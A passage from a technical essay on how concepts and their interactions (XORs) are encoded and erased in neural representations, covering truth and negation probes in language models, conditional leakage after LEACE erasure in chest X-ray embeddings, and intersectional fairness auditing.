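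Interference could also produce an interaction in a model that never needs the AND. Suppose the same neurons help encode both A and B, and respond to A slightly less when B is present. In the notation above, adding A moves the representation by 2α + 2γ when B is present and by 2α − 2γ when B is absent, so any systematic difference between the two shifts is an interaction feature.

Alternatively, the model may compute combinations because they help it predict text. It could do this selectively, or compute many in early layers and use only some of them later. Selective computation explains has_not XOR label well but has_alice XOR has_not poorly.

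Whatever the cause, XORs can't in general be as prominent as the concepts they come from, or ordinary probes would fail far more often. Suppose someone trains a probe for A only on texts without B. In those texts ab equals −a, so training can't separate the two signals. If they are equally strong, the probe will weight them equally, and they will cancel out on texts with B. Yet Marks's probe for truth, trained on Alice's statements, also worked on Bob's. The XOR of has_not and has_alice was also less prominent than either concept. Among the directions of greatest variation in the data, has_not appeared in the first and has_alice in the third, but their XOR became visible only after the fifth.

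In Newgas's network, reading the XOR also requires larger weights, up to 13.3 compared with 4 for a single input. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, so they will tend to learn the single concept rather than the XOR.

### Truth and negation in newer models

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns one pair of concepts, truth and negation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds that three orthogonal directions in Llama-2 together encode these two concepts in statements about cities. If the model just added one vector for each concept, two directions would be enough.

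Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked truth and negation through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the interaction between the two accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a general truth direction accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements without "not" almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0.

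Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. If a codes truth and b codes affirmative statements, these directions are 2α + 2γ and 2α − 2γ, where α is the general effect of truth and γ is the interaction. Their inner product is negative only if γ is longer than α, so the interaction was stronger than the general effect of truth, and XORs are not always faint.

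The exception arises because the XOR of truth and negation is whether the city is in the named country. A model presumably has to look that up before it can work out whether the whole statement is true, so truth can equally be described as the XOR of "the city matches the country" and "the statement is negated". Parity is symmetric: if the labels are coded as ±1 and c = ab, then a = bc. Which of the three counts as the interaction therefore depends on which two the evaluator chose to label. Linearly erasing truth and negation from an early layer could leave the match between city and country readable, even though it may be the most basic fact of the three.

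These studies therefore confirm that newer models encode *useful* XORs. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) adds evidence that models also use them. It studies how models classify one sentence as supporting or contradicting another when either may contain a negation. The relevant XOR is whether exactly one sentence is negated, which matters only if both sentences describe the same event. The researchers could steer the model toward the intended answer by changing the parts of its representation that encode these two properties, and changing both worked more reliably than changing either alone.

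Support for *arbitrary* XORs is much weaker. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examines two timing variables, one for topic and one for language, in ten pretrained checkpoints. The interaction between them accounted for 10.1% of the variance between the mean representations of their nine combinations. Sampling noise alone produced 5.2% in artificial data with no interaction. On held-out halves of the documents, a model that added the two variables' effects explained 81.0% of the variance, compared with 78.2% for a model that fitted a separate mean to each combination.

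A linear probe can recover variables that explain only a small share of a representation's variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden variables through an untrained random network. About 100 neurons were enough for a linear probe to recover both variables almost perfectly, yet even in much wider networks the two variables linearly explained only about a fifth of the variance in the representation. Interpretability researchers may therefore be able to read an XOR with a probe even when it is far from prominent. For someone trying to hide a combination, this means that a faint signal can still reveal it, even if nothing in the model uses that signal.

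### Combinations of three

The explanations imply different things about combinations of three concepts. If XORs are a by-product of interference, they should fade as more concepts are involved, because a three-way effect requires B's influence on A to depend on C. Newgas notes that the toy network's circuit extends to three inputs, with eight kinds of neuron instead of four, but that the error grows quickly with the number of inputs. Wider layers could offset some of this. Hänni and colleagues prove that one wide enough layer can make the ANDs of any fixed number of concepts readable, again for inputs with few concepts present. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) finds that, in small trained networks, wider hidden layers encode more of an interaction between two variables.

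If models compute combinations because they are useful, a triple should appear wherever a task requires it, even if other triples are faint. The task in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* requires one because the answer depends on whether the first sentence is negated, whether the second is, and whether the events match. But models can't compute every combination. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that for some families of such yes-or-no tasks, computing the outputs takes a wider network than storing them.

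If XORs are simply less salient than the concepts they combine, an XOR of XORs should be even less salient, unless the model represents one of the inner XORs as a concept in its own right. In Marks's data, has_alice XOR has_not XOR label appears to combine three concepts, but it combines only two if the model already represents whether the city matches the country, because has_not XOR label encodes that match.

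The number of dimensions also limits the strongest version of the claim, that *every* XOR of any number of concepts is linearly readable. A theorem by Forster about matrices of signs implies that this takes about 2^(n/2) dimensions for n concepts that can occur in all combinations. Llama-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so the claim could hold there for at most 24 concepts. The limit doesn't rule out reading the XOR of every pair or triple in a much larger set.

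## Recovering one concept when another is known

In the parity example, someone who knew neither concept could learn nothing about either from the representation, but someone who knew the first could recover the second exactly. People often know one concept because organisations share representations for a purpose. A hospital might share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images, so that others can train a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The images also show whether the patient has a chest tube, which the hospital wants to hide because it reveals past invasive treatment. He et al. studied this situation mathematically and on real X-rays.

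Let W be the label that recipients may predict, here pneumothorax, and Z the attribute to hide, here the tube. (W no longer stands for the whitening matrix in the LEACE formula.)

### What the permitted label already gives away

Doctors use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax, so the diagnosis is good evidence of a tube. In the X-rays that He and colleagues used, 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without one. Guessing Z from W alone is called *imputation*, and it requires no access to the representation. The information about Z that the representation adds to W is conditional leakage, I(X; Z | W) in the earlier notation.

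The distinction comes from research on attacks against trained models. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tried to find the Hispanic patients in a set of hospital records, using either imputation or an attack with full access to a model trained on those records. They checked the 100 records that each method rated most likely. When the attacker had 5,000 similar records, imputation was right 62% of the time and the attack on the model 64%. With only 50 similar records, imputation was right 24% of the time and the attack on the model 50%. How much a model adds therefore depends on what the attacker already knows.

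Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call the part that follows from the label *fundamental leakage*, because revealing a label also reveals what it implies. They proved that a useful representation must leak more than this about some attribute if the labels are noisy enough that every input could have any label. If the representation improves guesses about the label by some factor, then for some attribute it improves on guesses made from the label alone by at least the same factor. By contrast, He and colleagues aim only to hide one attribute chosen in advance.

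To measure imputation, they use the AUROC of W as a score for Z. If someone draws one image with a tube and one without, the diagnosis ranks them correctly in 78.45% of cases and ties in 20.25%. Counting ties as half gives 0.886. In general the value is

1/2 + |P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0)| / 2

He and colleagues call this the *imputation ceiling*. If there is no conditional leakage, the representation contains no information about Z beyond what W provides, so no score computed from it can exceed the ceiling. A score above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage.

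An attacker's score below the ceiling doesn't show that erasure worked, although evaluators have treated it as reassuring. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) erased sex from face representations meant to show only whether a person was smiling. Their attacker identified sex correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the best guess from the smile label alone. They concluded that the representation reveals no more about sex than the task prediction does. But an attacker that does worse than the label alone hasn't used even the label's information, so the comparison can't show whether the representation contains more.

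Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) had described a similar problem with probes of language models in *Conditional probing*. Researchers often probe a representation for part of speech, do the same with the word alone, and subtract the second score from the first. A representation that encoded only the cases where a word has an unusual part of speech would score worse than the word alone and seem to add nothing. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the first probe both the word and the representation. In ELMo, an older language model, the usual subtraction showed part-of-speech information falling from 0.20 bits in one layer to 0.16 in the next. With the word included, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20.

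He and colleagues likewise give their attacker the true diagnosis along with the representation. They compute the AUROC separately for patients with and without pneumothorax, then average the two, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. The diagnosis is constant within a group, so imputation alone scores 0.5 on this *conditional AUROC*.

### Why a representation can't be guarded both ways

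Let q be the share of samples with W = 1. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares that have Z among samples with W = 1 and W = 0, μ₁ and μ₀ the mean representations of those two groups, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between X and Z inside them. The law of total covariance splits the overall covariance into an average of the covariances within the groups and a term for the differences between them:

Cov(X, Z) = q c₁ + (1 − q) c₀ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

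Suppose W and Z are associated, so ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ. Suppose also that a linear probe can still find W, so μ₁ and μ₀ differ by the equal-means theorem. The last term is then nonzero. If X linearly guards Z in the whole population, the left side is zero, so c₁ and c₀ can't both be zero, and a linear probe can find Z within at least one of the groups. If c₁ and c₀ are both zero, the left side equals the last term, and a linear probe can find Z in the whole population. So the hospital can't hide the tube from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis unless it also removes the linear signal for the diagnosis.

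A constructed example shows how an erased concept can still be recovered when another is known. Suppose half of all patients have pneumothorax, and 80% of these have a tube, compared with 20% of the others. The representation has two coordinates, W and Z, each coded as 0 or 1. LEACE deletes one direction, leaving only W − 0.6Z, up to scale and a constant.

| Patients | Share | W − 0.6Z |
|---|---|---|
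| Pneumothorax and tube | 40% | 0.4 |
| Pneumothorax only | 10% | 1 |
| Tube only | 10% | −0.6 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 |

X averages 0.2 both for patients with a tube and for patients without one, so it linearly guards the tube. But within each diagnosis, X is exactly 0.6 lower for patients with a tube, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use X to identify every patient who has one.

The edit also makes the diagnosis harder to read. The two largest groups, patients with both and patients with neither, were 1 apart on W and are now 0.4 apart. With realistic noise, a linear classifier would confuse them more often. The hospital would lose accuracy to hide an association that the diagnosis itself reveals.

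Erasers designed for full independence run into the same conflict. Suppose X were independent of Z both overall and within each value of W. The distribution of X among samples with Z would be a mixture of its distributions for W = 1 and W = 0, and among samples without Z it would be a mixture of the same two distributions in different proportions. These mixtures can match only if the two distributions are identical, in which case X contains no information about W. Simai and colleagues, whose nonlinear eraser is designed for overall independence, accept the related limit that no method can both erase a concept and keep all the other information if the two are entangled.

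Choosing the linear projection more carefully doesn't help either. Holstege and colleagues designed one that hides Z while keeping the covariance between the representation and a task label unchanged. By the formula above, preserving that covariance guarantees a leak within groups whenever W and Z are associated.

### Leaks between independent concepts

When W and Z are independent, ρ₁ equals ρ₀ and the last term disappears, so the formula no longer implies a leak, but one is still possible. For a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE deletes only the direction of the overall covariance. He and colleagues prove that the covariance within a group survives unless it lies along that direction. If c₁ and c₀ are nonzero and point along different lines, at least one survives.

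Conditional leakage is connected to the interaction features that probes have found in language models. Let w and z be the two labels coded as +1 and −1, and write the mean of each cell as μ + αw + βz + γwz, as before. Having a tube shifts the mean by 2β + 2γ in patients with pneumothorax and by 2β − 2γ in the rest. If W is evenly split and independent of Z, the overall shift is 2β. LEACE deletes the direction of β, so the shifts that remain in the two groups are +2γ and −2γ, minus any part of γ that the projection also removes. The linear leak within groups is then the interaction feature. He and colleagues don't draw this connection, and no one has tested it on a trained model.

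### The chest X-ray study

He and colleagues used CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 of them, a chest tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. The researchers chose this set partly because experts had marked the tubes directly on the images and because, according to the networks' documentation, the networks they tested had not been trained on these X-rays. The main network was RAD-DINO, which turns a chest X-ray into a list of 768 numbers. They fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. For each attack, they trained a logistic regression, which is a linear probe, and an MLP, and kept whichever did better on validation data.

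On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new patients, an attacker who saw only the erased representation reached 0.804. This is below the imputation ceiling of 0.886, so an evaluator who compared the attack with the diagnosis alone would have found no excess leakage. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis reached a conditional AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), compared with 0.870 before erasure. When He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis to see what noise alone could produce, the upper limit was 0.578.

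LEACE therefore passed two common audits even though the tube remained readable within diagnosis groups. It would have failed a marginal test that compared the nonlinear probe's 0.804 with 0.5, since the difference shows that the probe could still find the tube. But such a test can't show how much of the 0.804 comes from the diagnosis and how much from the representation.

The conditional score also depends heavily on a few images. Each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Each of these is paired with about 3,174 images that show neither, so the 34 images make up slightly more than half of the weight in the average.

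The accuracy losses followed the pattern of the two-coordinate example. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.614 for distinguishing images with both pneumothorax and a tube from images with neither, but only from 0.886 to 0.808 for pneumothorax without a tube. An MLP classifier's overall AUROC barely fell, from 0.918 to 0.897, so LEACE had mostly made the diagnosis harder to recover linearly without destroying the information.

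Another erasure method made the conditional leak worse than no erasure. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) use linear regression to predict each representation from the patient's protected attributes, then subtract the prediction. In one of their tests, this reduced a linear probe's AUROC for sex from 0.979 to 0.507. But when He and colleagues applied the method to chest tubes, an MLP attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP, another medical network.

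The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose the representation contains only W, and so has no conditional leakage. W averages 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the others, so the method subtracts 0.6 more from W for each patient with a tube. The result is W − 0.6Z plus a constant, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell which patients have a tube. The method adds this information because it uses each patient's true tube status to compute the edit. LEACE can't add it because it applies the same map to every patient, though it would delete everything in a representation that contained only W.

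### How much of the leak is due to the grouping

He and colleagues tested whether the results generalise using CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, and 85 had enough images for every combination of the two attributes' values. Across four image networks, the conditional AUROC after LEACE averaged between 0.860 and 0.900. LEACE left at least 91.5% of the conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's excess over 0.5.

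These scores are weaker evidence about combinations than the X-ray scores, even though they look much worse. An ordinary MLP probe for Z that was not given W averaged between 0.863 and 0.903 on the same representations. Most of the leakage is nonlinear information about Z that LEACE was not designed to remove, and an evaluator could find it without looking within groups.

Attacks gained more from imputation when the attributes were more strongly associated, as the theory predicts. On average the unconditional AUROC exceeded the conditional one by only 0.003, but the gap was 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of the pairs. Leaving out one pair, smiling and high cheekbones, roughly halved the slope of this trend, though it remained positive.

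Linear attackers are a better test of the incompatibility result, which concerns linear probes. But LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, and estimation errors leave some linear signal in new data. On new CelebA faces, linear probes for Z alone averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 instead of 0.5. In the X-ray study, the linear attacker given the diagnosis had a conditional AUROC of 0.606, and the same kind of error could account for part of the excess over 0.5.

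He and colleagues therefore repeated the X-ray attack after fitting LEACE on the released representations, including those of the test patients, but not on the attacker's training data. With RAD-DINO, the linear attacker still scored 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. For the other two networks, the scores ranged from 0.526 to 0.576. When they replaced LEACE with an eraser that works within each diagnosis, the RAD-DINO scores fell to 0.502 and 0.483.

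This is the cleanest evidence that guarding a concept overall leaves a linear leak within groups. The leak is small. An MLP attacker in the same setting had a conditional AUROC of 0.740, so most of what remained was nonlinear. He and colleagues ran this analysis after the main experiment and reported no intervals for the linear scores. Those scores are probably somewhat noisy, because the guarantee covers all the fitted data together and the test patients are only part of that data. With the network DINOv2, the linear attacker still scored 0.539 among patients without pneumothorax after erasure within each diagnosis.

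### Erasing within each group

The eraser that works within each diagnosis is called *Task-Conditional LEACE* (TC-LEACE). It uses the LEACE formula but deletes the directions of the two within-group covariances between X and Z, c₁ and c₀, instead of the direction of the overall covariance. This is equivalent to applying LEACE to two numerical targets. The first equals Z − ρ₁ when W = 1 and zero otherwise, and the second equals Z − ρ₀ when W = 0 and zero otherwise. (*LEACE* notes that the formula also works for numerical targets, but the guarantee then covers only squared-error regression.) TC-LEACE therefore also moves the representations as little as possible among linear edits that set both within-group covariances to zero.

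In the two-coordinate example, TC-LEACE deletes the tube's coordinate and keeps the diagnosis. Fitting it requires both labels, but the hospital can then apply the same map to every image without knowing the diagnosis. Eid and colleagues use a separate projection for each label, so they have to predict the label before they can choose a projection.

TC-LEACE gives up on hiding Z in the population as a whole. With c₁ and c₀ at zero, the law of total covariance reduces to

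Cov(X, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(X, W)

so a linear probe for the tube will succeed whenever a linear probe can find the diagnosis and the two are associated. The results for RAD-DINO show this trade.

| AUROC on new patients | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
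| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by about a quarter as much as LEACE did, with nearly the same conditional leakage. A marginal probe would rank TC-LEACE as leakier because it leaves the association with the diagnosis intact.

The linear attacker did slightly better within groups after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, even though TC-LEACE is designed to remove this signal. The increase came from patients without pneumothorax. In that group, the eraser had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube. For the other two networks, the better attacker's conditional AUROC was also about 0.02 higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, although the MLP attacker alone showed no clear difference.

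On CelebA, TC-LEACE failed one of the tests that He and colleagues had set in advance. They predicted that it would reduce the part of the linear accuracy loss that comes from comparing samples with different values of Z. This loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007, but after they corrected for twelve tests, the p-values ranged from 0.056 to 0.109, above their limit of 0.05. The benefit was concentrated in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, where TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss. In the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one and has almost no association to preserve.

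The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes mainly from strongly associated labels, and the only realistic example is one pair of labels from one hospital. He and colleagues had also explored the X-ray data before fixing their hypotheses, whereas they kept most of the CelebA data untouched until the main experiment. They studied only yes-or-no labels and linear erasers. A nonlinear attacker still detects the tube after either method, and they don't offer a nonlinear eraser that works within groups.

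They also assume that W should stay readable. If both concepts are unwanted, as with viruses and laboratory instructions, the conflict disappears, because an eraser can also make μ₁ and μ₀ equal. With c₁ = c₀ = 0 as well, all four cells have the same mean, so by the equal-means theorem no linear probe can find either concept, their conjunction or their parity. This follows from the formulas above, but no one has published a test of it. Erasing concepts this way requires deleting up to three directions for two concepts, and up to 2^k − 1 for k concepts. For ten concepts that could mean 1,023 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of a RAD-DINO representation.

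## Fairness on each attribute and unfairness at their intersections

The same problem arises in algorithmic fairness, with decisions instead of representations. An employer who wants a classifier to treat people alike regardless of race or gender usually compares acceptance rates one attribute at a time. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) showed how a classifier can pass every such comparison and still be as unfair as possible. In their example, race and gender are independent, each splits the population in half, and the classifier accepts only Black men and white women.

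| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts black and white applicants at the same rate, and men and women at the same rate. But it accepts everyone in two of the four combinations of race and gender, and nobody in the other two. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

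This example repeats the parity pattern. Let a = +1 for Black applicants and b = +1 for men. The classifier accepts an applicant exactly when ab = +1, so its decision contains the same information as the representation X = ab.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, use the same table to explain a US court case, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*. Five Black women sued the company over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge worried about a proliferation of protected classes. The number of classes does grow quickly, since d yes-or-no attributes give 2^d cells, or 3^d − 1 groups if a group may leave some attributes unspecified.

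### Subgroup fairness and the size of groups

Kearns and colleagues' remedy is *subgroup fairness*, which imposes a fairness condition on every group in a large class. For acceptance rates, the condition on each group g is

P(g) × | P(accept) − P(accept | g) | ≤ γ

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. Black men in the example make up a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points above average, so their weighted gap is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. A second version of the condition compares false-positive rates, meaning how often the classifier accepts people it should reject.

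Multiplied out, the left side equals the absolute covariance between the decision and group membership. With a tolerance of zero, subgroup fairness therefore requires the decision to have zero covariance with membership in every group in the class. This is the condition for linear guardedness, applied to a one-coordinate representation. By the identity for conjunctions, the 1/8 in the example comes entirely from the decision's covariance with the product ab.

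The class can't contain every possible group, because an auditor could then define a group as exactly the people a classifier misclassifies, and any classifier that makes mistakes would be unfair to that group. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the class to groups with simple definitions, such as conjunctions of attributes or linear threshold functions, which add up weighted attributes and compare the sum with a cut-off.

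Weighting each group's gap by the group's size makes the condition testable. An acceptance rate estimated from five people is mostly noise, and among thousands of small groups some will show a large gap by chance. The weighted gap is an average over the whole sample, so its error doesn't grow as the group shrinks. An auditor can estimate the weighted gap for all 2^d cells at once with a sample that grows in proportion to d.

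The condition gives small groups weak protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, it permits any treatment of a group that makes up 1% of the population. It allows a gap of 50 percentage points for a group of 2% and a gap of two points for a group of 50%. Rare concepts easily form groups this small. The earlier example had a flag for two 1% concepts, which marked every text with both concepts but only 1% of all texts. If the flag is the decision and the texts with both concepts are the group, the gap is 99 points. But only one text in 10,000 belongs to the group, so the weighted gap is 0.000099, and the flag would pass an audit with a tolerance of 0.001.

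Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, give an example in which the weighted measure stays the same despite a large change in acceptance rates. One group contains 1% of the population, and 990 other groups contain 0.1% each. At first the classifier accepts everyone in the larger group and half the people in each of the others. Later it still accepts everyone in the larger group, but it accepts everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495. For 99% of people, the gap between their group's acceptance rate and the average grows from half a point to about 50 points. The largest gap weighted by group size is 0.00495 both before and after, because it belongs to the 1% group both times.

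However, this counts only the exact cells. If the class also contains a broader group that covers the 495 rejected cells, that group's weighted gap is about 0.25, which an auditor could easily measure. Weighting by size is therefore most harmful when the badly treated groups are small and no simple rule describes them all.

*Differential fairness*, a rival definition, ignores group size and takes the ratio between the best and worst groups' results. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) points out that making the best group worse off improves the score. A model with success rates of 50% and 60% for its worst and best groups counts as fairer than one with 65% and 95%, though both groups do better under the second. Differential fairness also needs a reliable estimate for every small group, which weighting by group size was meant to avoid.

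### Why auditing is a learning problem

An auditor receives people's protected attributes and the classifier's decisions, and must either name a group whose weighted gap is too large or declare the classifier fair. Checking any one group takes a few averages, but finding such a group is hard because there are exponentially many to search.

This search is equivalent to training a classifier. Suppose the audited classifier accepts half of all applicants, and someone tries to predict its decisions by guessing "accept" for members of group g and "reject" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

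1/2 + 2 × P(g) × ( P(accept | g) − 1/2 )

For Black men this is 1/2 + 2/8 = 75%, and the guesses are indeed right in three of the four cells. If the group's acceptance rate is below average, swapping the two guesses gives the same advantage. So every group with a large weighted gap is a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance, and every rule that predicts them better than chance defines a group with a weighted gap. Kearns and colleagues prove on this basis that auditing a class of groups is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning* of that class, which means finding a rule somewhat better than chance whenever some rule in the class is. ("Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to be perfect.)

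Unless the classifier accepts exactly half of the applicants, accuracy is misleading because the share of correct guesses also depends on the size of the group. The most accurate rule may therefore not pick out the most unfairly treated group. Accuracy was misleading for probes of rare conjunctions too. Hsu and colleagues deal with this by searching among groups of one size at a time. Kearns and colleagues instead give each person a score, the decision minus the overall acceptance rate, and look for the group whose members' scores have the largest or smallest total. Dividing this total by the number of people in the sample gives the covariance between the decision and membership in the group.

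The equivalence means that auditing is as hard as learning. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, there are populations for which no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the auditing problem, even for groups as simple as conjunctions or linear threshold functions. But engineers routinely train good classifiers on problems that are hard in this worst-case sense, and Kearns and colleagues argue that the same methods will often find unfair groups in real data.

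When a search finds a group, anyone can check the result on new data, even if the method comes with no guarantee. Finding no group is much weaker evidence, since the method may have missed one. Kearns and colleagues' implementation fits a linear regression of the scores on the protected attributes and uses the predicted scores to define the group. Hsu and colleagues note that this shortcut has no guarantee. It fails on the four-cell table, where the scores are +1/2 in two cells and −1/2 in the other two, and average zero for each race and each gender. The regression therefore gives both attributes a weight of zero and finds no group. Yet "Black men" is a linear threshold function of a and b, so it belongs to the class that the regression is supposed to search. Adding the product ab to the regression would reveal the pattern.

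Hsu and colleagues also found that when the attributes follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, auditing becomes easier for linear threshold functions whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. For these, they give an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the worst weighted gap, in polynomial time for any fixed precision. But if the boundary may lie anywhere, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful result, assuming that learning with errors, a problem cryptographers rely on, is as hard as they believe.

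In the hard case, the classifier divides the population into thin stripes across a secret direction in the space of attributes, and accepts and rejects alternate stripes. Two groups can then overlap only in a narrow strip inside one accepted stripe. One group contains everyone above the strip's lower edge, and the other contains everyone below its upper edge. Together they cover the population once and the strip twice, so at least one of them has too high an acceptance rate. But without the secret direction, an efficient auditor can't tell these decisions from coin flips, so it can't even establish that an unfair group exists.

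Neither result settles the question for yes-or-no concepts, which are not Gaussian. If there are only a few concepts, an auditor can check every combination, so the hardness results matter only when the list is long or the attributes take continuous values.

### The game between a Learner and an Auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use auditing to train fair classifiers. They set up a game between two algorithms, a Learner that chooses classifiers and an Auditor that chooses groups. In each round:

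- The Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest error plus penalties for unfairness to the groups found so far.
- The Auditor looks at the average decisions of all the Learner's classifiers so far and finds the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the group adds to the penalties.

The penalties change how much individual mistakes count against the Learner. Wrongly accepting a member of a group counts more if the group's false-positive rate is too high and less if it is too low. The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the Learner's classifiers at random for each decision.

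If both algorithms can solve their learning problems perfectly, one version of the game comes close to the most accurate fair classifier in a polynomial number of rounds. The experiments used a simpler version called *fictitious play*, which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. They also used linear regression in place of the perfect solvers.

The main experiment used data on 1,994 US communities. Classifiers used 122 features to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so always predicting "low crime" would give an error of 30%. Eighteen features related to race counted as protected, and the Auditor could choose any group defined by a linear threshold function of them. Most runs stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The resulting classifiers ranged from an error of about 21% with no unfairness to an error of 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025. The gap would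 be 0.025 if, for example, low-crime communities in one group made up a quarter of the sample and had a false-positive rate ten points away from the average.

"No unfairness", at the low end of that range, means that the regression found none, but the regression can miss groups that are treated unfairly. The researchers measured everything on the training data because they were testing whether the game converges, not how well the classifiers generalise.

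In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to equalise false-positive rates on each protected attribute separately. They used the crime data and three other datasets, about law students, school pupils and adults' incomes, with between 3 and 18 protected features. The Auditor often found substantial unfairness to subgroups, although nobody had designed the classifiers to hide any. Molina and Loiseau note that across these classifiers and datasets, unfairness on single attributes and at intersections was sometimes uncorrelated, sometimes correlated and sometimes equal.

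### Removing intersections from representations

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) studied this question for concept removal in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*. They extended INLP, which repeatedly trains linear classifiers and deletes the directions they use, to several attributes at once. They compared three versions, which differed in what the classifiers had to predict.

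The first dataset consisted of tweets labelled as hate speech or not, with four binary attributes of the author: gender, age, location and race. One version of INLP used a classifier for each attribute. Another used a classifier for each of the 16 full intersections, such as young white women in the US. The last used a classifier for each of the 80 groups that the four attributes can define, from "women" to the full intersections. The second dataset contained short biographies of nurses and surgeons, with gender and the wealth of the person's country as attributes, which define four full intersections and eight groups in all.

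In principle, the intersectional versions can remove information that the single-attribute version can't detect. A linear classifier for "white women" can use the interaction feature, the direction in which the representation covaries with the product of race and gender. This feature doesn't help linear classifiers predict race or gender separately if the four combinations of race and gender are equally common.

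Deleting the directions of all 80 classifiers in every round ruined the tweet representations within about four rounds. Subramanian and colleagues therefore deleted only one direction per round, the principal component of the classifiers' weights, which captures as much as one direction can of what the classifiers share. This keeps the representations usable, but no single round removes everything the classifiers found.

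They then trained a classifier for the main task on the edited representations and compared its true-positive rate (the share of actual positives it detects) for each group with its rate for the population. For each method, they picked the fairest model that lost no more than 5% or 10% of its performance on development data. Each entry below shows the average gap over all groups, then the largest gap, in percentage points.

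| Groups used to fit INLP | Hate speech, 5% | Hate speech, 10% | Occupation, 5% | Occupation, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 10.2 / 33.8 | 10.2 / 33.8 | 10.0 / 35.0 | 10.0 / 35.0 |
| Single attributes | 7.9 / 33.3 | 7.6 / 24.2 | 8.7 / 29.1 | 8.7 / 29.1 |
| Full intersections | 8.3 / 31.2 | 6.4 / 25.8 | 9.0 / 31.3 | 9.0 / 31.3 |
| All groups | 8.6 / 45.3 | 5.4 / 19.9 | 9.0 / 24.2 | 8.8 / 22.4 |

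Intersectional removal clearly helped in only one of the four settings. On hate speech with the 10% allowance, the average gap was 5.4 points with all groups, compared with 7.6 with single attributes, at almost the same F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall). With the 5% allowance, single attributes gave the smaller average gap, and using all groups left one group with a gap of 45.3 points, larger than before any removal.

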